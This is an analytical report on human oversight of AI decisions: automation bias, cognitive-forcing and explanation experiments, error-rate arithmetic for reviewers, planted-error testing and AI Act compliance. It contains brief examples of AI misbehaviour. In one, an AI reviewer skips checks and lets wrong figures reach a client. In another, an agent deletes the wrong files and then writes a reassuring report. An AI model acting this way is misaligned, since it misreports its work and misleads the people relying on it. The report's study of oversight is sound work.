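The White House memorandum says that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. There are good reasons to think it can. Software could compare every proposed target with recent satellite images and lists of schools and hospitals, a check that a tired analyst might skip. Slow review can also endanger civilians, because a building that was empty in the morning may be full by the afternoon. People under stress can kill civilians even when their systems give them correct data, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* did when they mistook an airliner for a hostile aircraft.

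The main objection is that armed forces may use the time they save to attack more targets instead of checking each one more carefully. Suppose staff without AI approve 50 targets a day and 4% are wrong, leading to two wrong strikes. With AI they approve 1,000 a day and 1% are wrong. The error rate has fallen by three quarters, but wrong strikes have risen from two to ten a day. Supporters could reply that if the military were going to attack 1,000 targets anyway, unaided review would have let through 40 errors. Whether AI protects civilians therefore depends partly on whether it changes how many targets the military attacks.

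Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, where there is little to confuse a sensor. City streets are harder to interpret because a child crouching by the road, for example, could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

The case for AI is most convincing when officers use the software to find reasons not to strike. Following a mistaken warning that a building is a school means losing a target, at least for a while, whereas following a mistaken recommendation to attack may kill the people inside. However, an officer may take the absence of a warning as proof that a building is safe to hit.

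### How little has been measured

No publicly available data show how many wrong targets reviewers catch in any of these systems, or whether they catch more with AI than without it. The nine-country aircraft identification study measured how people respond to AI advice, but its participants were members of the public doing an online task. The numbers from real wars come from a few officers' recollections, a sample whose results the army has not published, and a count of strikes.

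Even basic information about American reviews is scarce. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials would not say which weapons had been through the directive's approval process. Some secrecy is reasonable because an enemy could exploit a list of errors that reviewers tend to miss, but that risk is a weaker reason to withhold an overall error rate from an exercise.

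*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence law in June 2026. The draft would improve the records by requiring systems to log the data and logic behind target selection, and by setting up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. To calculate an error rate from those incidents, the Pentagon would also have to count the targets that people reviewed without incident. The draft makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

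## Procedures that reduce over-reliance, and how to test them

Armed forces do not publish how many wrong targets their reviewers catch, but a hospital or benefits office could measure how many of an AI system's errors its own staff catch. It could also try to help them catch more by changing when they see the system's output and what they see with it.

### Making reviewers think first

Psychologists call procedures that interrupt people who are about to accept an answer without thinking "cognitive forcing". The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). For example, a hospital might require doctors to consider a second diagnosis before settling on the first.

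*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea on AI advice with 199 online participants. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI system suggested answers, but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others decided first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient to replace.

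| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answer on pictures the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right answer on all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing procedures more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people working without AI still did much better on the same pictures. Overall accuracy barely changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people under forcing answered correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw its suggestion immediately. Forcing seems to have made people more suspicious of good suggestions as well as bad ones. The three procedures did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to think that deciding before seeing the suggestion works better than waiting half a minute for it.

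Having reviewers decide before they see the AI system's output leaves a record of their unaided judgement, which an organisation can use to calculate its own reviewers' automation bias. But the procedure does not remove the system's influence. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* judged first, and on average they still moved about halfway towards the AI system's figure, and further under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the system is about as accurate as the expert, but harmful when the system is badly wrong.

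The order also matters when AI summarises the evidence instead of recommending a decision. In *First Impressions* (2026), a shopping experiment, AI summaries swayed people's opinion of a product more when they came before customers' reviews than after them. The reviews had the same influence in either position. A benefits officer who reads both the claimant's letter and the AI summary could therefore read the letter first, which takes no extra time.

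Reviewers take much longer if they must make a full judgement before seeing the output. In the imaginary benefits office that receives 600 recommendations a day, staff need 15 minutes to decide a case without software and 12 minutes to review a recommendation. If they had to decide every case first, the software would save no time. The office could reserve this procedure for proposed refusals or for a random sample. A 30-second wait is shorter, but over 600 recommendations it adds five hours a day unless reviewers use the wait to read the file.

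Another option is to make reviewers give reasons. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this, but *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* mentions it among the methods that have reduced over-reliance. The paper also warns that too much disruption can make people perform worse.

People tend to dislike these procedures. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants preferred and trusted the designs with which they performed worst when the AI's suggestions were wrong. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in fields such as healthcare to tolerate the extra effort better than consumers, who usually abandon systems that demand it. An employer can make the procedure compulsory, but a hurried reviewer can still type in a first answer without thinking.

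Later research has weakened the case for cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing procedures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They failed especially among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who also gained less in the experiment with meals. *Who Does What?* cites studies in which forcing may even have increased automation bias. Cognitive forcing is still worth trying, but an organisation cannot assume it will work for its own task and staff.

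### Explanations, scores and warnings

An explanation should help a reviewer see when a system has gone wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered questions from an American law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI system was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

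On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI system 84%. People who saw the system's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Also highlighting the words behind the answer did not raise accuracy further (88%), and explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either. On beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong, which raised accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong. On book reviews, though, an explanation made people about five percentage points more accurate when the system was wrong, possibly because its mistakes were easy to see.

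Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the argument for the opposite answer whenever the system was unsure. People then agreed with the system less often on those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because a reviewer who doubts an answer still has to find the right one.

More recent work suggests that explanations help when checking an answer takes less effort than working it out. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under this condition. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* fits this pattern. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations made them less likely to follow wrong suggestions than no explanation did, and full explanations worked better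 still. People can check a proposed path by adding up a few numbers, but when shown a beer review with highlighted words, they must still read the rest to know whether the highlights are misleading.

The benefit of showing a system's uncertainty is less clear. Bansal and colleagues had no group that saw the answer without the confidence score, so they could not measure the score's effect. In the experiment with meals, adding a message about the system's uncertainty to the explanation made no significant difference. Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of confidence scores as inconsistent.

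People interpret the same confidence score differently. In a sample from Bansal and colleagues' study, 90 participants mentioned using the score, and about a quarter of them had a personal cut-off below which they distrusted the system. Most cut-offs were between 80% and 100%, but the lowest was 65%. One reviewer may therefore accept an output that a colleague would check. An organisation could test a cut-off and replace the scores below it with a label such as "check closely". None of these experiments tested such labels, which could make reviewers careless about errors in high-confidence outputs.

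Hiding the recommendation altogether is a more drastic option. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefit more than others from an explanation without a recommendation. To hide the recommendation in facial recognition, the police would have to remove the word "match" from the screen and also mix in pairs that the software had rejected, because a reviewer who receives only alerts knows that the software matched every pair. The extra pairs would take time to review, but they could also serve as test cases.

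Warnings take little effort to add. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical context in which warnings made people less likely to adopt a biased system's errors. But in the experiment with Estonian students, a text on ChatGPT's limitations mainly led them to reject more correct answers. Telling reviewers the system's actual error rate may work better.

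*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that a wrong impression of the error rate can lead a reviewer to check too little, although the reviewer it tested was an AI model. When the prompt gave an error rate of 3% for drafts that were wrong 30% of the time, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in nine of the 40. When the prompt gave the true rate, the model checked something in every review and no wrong figure reached the client. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system. If the true error rate is very low, though, accurate expectations may lead people to check less.

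### When review makes results worse

A remedy for over-reliance can help reviewers catch more errors without improving decisions overall. Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight can introduce new errors, and that its most demanding form requires people both to fix wrong outputs and to leave correct ones alone. A simple formula combines these two requirements.

Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. After review, the errors that remain are the uncaught ones, *e*(1 − *c*), plus the new ones, (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is therefore

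*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time, and reviewers catch 40% of its errors but overturn 3% of its correct outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, 500 are wrong. The reviewers correct 200 of these and leave 300. They also overturn 285 of the 9,500 correct outputs. The result is 585 errors, a rate of 5.85%, which is 85 more errors than the organisation would have made without any review.

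Review reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or

*c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

At an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 19, so to reduce errors, reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. These reviewers are only about 13 times as likely. If the system were wrong 10% of the time, the threshold would be 9 and the same reviewers would lower the error rate to 8.7%. If it were wrong 1% of the time, the threshold would be 99 and they would raise the error rate to about 3.6%. The more accurate a system is, the better its reviewers must be at telling wrong outputs from correct ones to avoid adding errors.

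Reviewing fewer cases can help. Suppose half of the 500 errors are among the 1,000 outputs about which the system is least confident. If the same reviewers check only those, they correct 100 errors and introduce about 23 new ones. The error rate falls to about 4.2%, which is lower than if they reviewed everything or nothing, and they do a tenth of the work of a full review. This depends on how well the organisation can tell which outputs are doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) mentions two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other only 29.6%.

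Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose the 10,000 outputs are medical scans that software has declared healthy, and 500 of the patients are actually ill. Without review, all 500 go untreated. With review, 300 go untreated and 285 healthy people have an unnecessary second scan. If a missed illness is ten times as bad as an unnecessary scan, review reduces the total harm from the equivalent of 5,000 unnecessary scans to 3,285, even though the number of errors rises from 500 to 585. With these figures, review is worthwhile if a missed illness is more than about 1.4 times as bad as an unnecessary scan (285 ÷ 200), before counting the reviewers' time.

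Review can also increase harm. If the software recommends emergency payments, and delaying a correct payment is twice as bad as making a wrong one, review raises the harm from 500 units to 870. An organisation has to decide how bad each type of error is before it can tell whether its reviewers help.

The same calculation should include the reviewers' time. In *Counting the Bandages*, misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft. But a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases, and each such error led to a loss of 600 minutes, or 135 minutes averaged over all cases. The extra checking would have been wasteful only if each error had led to a loss of less than about 95 minutes.

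### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer can improve or worsen the result, depending on how the organisation combines the two verdicts. The table covers the same system and reviewers as before, on the assumption that the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| One reviewer | 40% | 3% | 5.85% |
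| Two reviewers, and either can overturn | 64% | 5.9% | 7.4% |
| Two reviewers, and both must agree to overturn | 16% | 0.1% | 4.3% |
| Two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements | 35% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

The EU's two-person rule for biometric identification corresponds to the third row, because either person can block a match. It works well when acting on a false match is much worse than missing a real one. For ordinary paperwork, adding a third reviewer gives the lowest error rate, and that reviewer sees only about 8% of cases.

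The main drawback is the staff time needed for two people to review every case. An organisation can test whether both reviewers miss the same errors by giving them the same cases with known errors and counting how many errors neither catches. If each reviewer misses 60% of errors and their mistakes are independent, 36% of errors should get past both. If 55% do, the second reviewer is adding little.

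### Testing reviewers with known errors

To use the formula, an organisation has to measure all three quantities. It can estimate *e* by having experts work out the right answer for a random sample of outputs. It can measure *c* with seeded test cases, as airports do when they insert fictional weapons into X-ray images. To measure *f*, it needs cases where the system's output is known to be correct.

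If a reviewer catches all 29 planted errors, the result supports a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Someone who catches only 90% of errors in the long run would catch all 29 with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, which is below the 5% threshold, and the probability is lower for anyone less able. A perfect score on 28 errors is not enough, because 0.9²⁸ is about 5.2%. The table gives the results needed for other claims.

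| Claim, with 95% confidence | Result needed |
|---|---|
| Catches at least 80% of errors | 14 of 14 |
| Catches at least 90% of errors | 29 of 29, or 45 of 46 |
| Catches at least 99% of errors | 299 of 299 |
| Overturns at most 2.1% of correct outputs | Accepts 142 of 142 |

The last row is included because 2.1% is roughly the highest rate at which the reviewers in the earlier example would no longer make things worse. Showing that reviewers meet this limit takes many more cases than showing that they have a good detection rate, and a test made up only of errors does not check it.

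The test is also hard to pass. A reviewer who catches 95% of errors on average has only a 23% chance of catching all 29, so a failure does not show that a reviewer catches fewer than 90% of errors. At one planted case a day, testing a single reviewer takes 29 working days, or about six weeks. An organisation can get an answer sooner by pooling results from several reviewers, but this measures the team's average and can hide one person who misses many errors.

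*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which tests scientific judgement with chemistry problems, sets out a careful way to make test cases. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy and introduces a single known error into another. The protocol also compares neutral instructions with explicit instructions to audit. If reviewers catch 50% of errors with neutral instructions and 80% when told to audit, they can recognise many errors that they do not normally look for, so more training in recognising errors would be the wrong remedy.

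### What planted errors miss

An organisation can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that some AI errors follow patterns that reviewing outputs does not reveal. For example, an agent might delete the wrong files and then write a sensible report. A reviewer could catch every planted mistake in such reports and never notice the missing files. Planted errors may also be more obvious than real ones, particularly if someone invented them hastily. Past mistakes found through complaints or audits are better material, though they exclude any that nobody has found.

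Frequent test cases also change the behaviour they measure. If a system is normally wrong once in 1,000 cases and the organisation plants an error in one of every 30, reviewers see errors far more often than they otherwise would. This may keep them alert, which is a good reason to continue, but the measured detection rate will then apply only while the organisation keeps planting errors that often.

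Testing whether staff detect errors doesn't show whether their corrections take effect. In Baltimore County, officials recognised a false gun alert within two minutes, but armed police still came. An organisation should therefore follow some planted cases through every later step, provided it can stop them before they do harm. Single test cases also can't reveal a pattern across many outputs, such as a system refusing one ethnic group more often than another.

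Even with these limits, tests during normal work would provide evidence that research mostly lacks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of largely artificial checking tasks.

### Testing compliance with the AI Act

When the AI Act's oversight duties begin to apply in December 2027, authorities will have to decide what counts as evidence that a system's overseers can do their job. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two extremes of testing this. One is a checklist, with items such as whether somebody has told the overseer about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. The other is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether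 they notice bad outputs and correct them properly.

A checklist costs little and an auditor can apply it to many organisations, but an overseer can satisfy every item without catching any errors. An experiment can measure whether overseers catch errors, but it requires people who know how to design and interpret it, and the result may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiment, for instance after a system update or a change of staff. For some duties, such as preventing unfair outcomes, people may not agree on the right answer.

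Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the result is not clear enough. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. It would be safer to base the decision on the stakes, so that a system that identifies suspects needs an experiment however good its paperwork is. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choices afterwards.

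Existing tools are closer to the checklist. Punzi and colleagues turned the Act's requirements for providers of recruitment systems into a list of guiding questions that help a provider collect evidence and notice gaps in it. Punzi and colleagues leave empirical and quantitative evaluation to future work.

The official Spanish guide includes a "forced error mode". AESIA expects the provider to build it and the deployer to use it before launch and as a training exercise, then analyse how people responded. In the insulin pump example, the doctor has to mark a deliberately unsuitable dose as wrong and enter the correct one.

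AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error in normal use could lead to a real one. This is sensible for insulin, but reviewers are likely to be more alert when they expect a test. If an organisation can reliably withdraw a planted case before anyone acts on it, testing during normal work is more informative. The guide's description of the mode also sets no minimum number of errors or pass mark. A deployer that planted three errors and saw its staff catch them all would learn very little, because someone who catches only half of all errors would catch all three one time in eight.

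### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that none required agencies to test how well people work with an algorithm before using it. For high-stakes uses, he proposes assuming that human oversight does not work until the agency shows that it does.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable, whether the decision needs human discretion and whether the algorithm is trustworthy. If people and the algorithm are to work together, developers would test the combination in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use it. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring its staff afterwards. Democratic approval would follow, and Green's model for this at the local level is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments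 need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

The first question matters because it cannot be answered by testing reviewers. Green points out that even perfect oversight would not prevent harm from a system that violates people's rights when it works correctly. If police reviewers rejected every false match, the public might still object to cameras that scan everyone in a street.

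The main objection to demanding proof is that it could block useful systems. Langer and colleagues worry that expensive compliance tests would burden providers and deployers, and that uncertainty about the rules could keep small businesses from using AI. Delay can also harm the people the rule is meant to protect. For example, an agency whose staff get 10% of 10,000 decisions a year wrong on their own would make 1,000 mistakes. With software and the mediocre reviewers from the earlier example, it would make 585 (5.85%). Each year spent gathering proof would therefore mean 415 avoidable mistakes, even though the reviewers make the software's own results slightly worse. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) emphasises this kind of comparison with what would happen without the AI.

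Green's proposal partly meets this objection. The agency would have to show that the algorithm improves human decisions, so the software in this example could pass. He also notes that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still improve its decisions in other ways. But the agency would also have to show that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. If it expected them to make the software more accurate, it would fail that test and might have to give up a system that would have prevented hundreds of mistakes. A better rule would let it use the software, as long as it stopped presenting the reviewers as a safeguard and found another safeguard for the most serious errors.

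Gathering basic evidence also takes less time than the objection suggests. In the benefits office, where a proper review takes 12 minutes, reviewing 29 cases with planted errors and 142 correct ones would take about 34 hours, or less than two hours for each of 20 reviewers. That would give only a team average, and preparing realistic cases would take more time. A firm with two reviewers would find it much harder, so providers could prepare shared sets of cases for their smaller customers.

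An agency can collect much of the remaining evidence without delaying decisions. For a few months, staff could decide cases as usual while the software makes recommendations they don't see. Experts could then examine a sample of cases where staff and the software disagree, and a smaller sample where they agree, to estimate how often each is wrong. Nobody would lose a benefit because of an untested system, and the agency would know how much the software needed correcting before it relied on human review.
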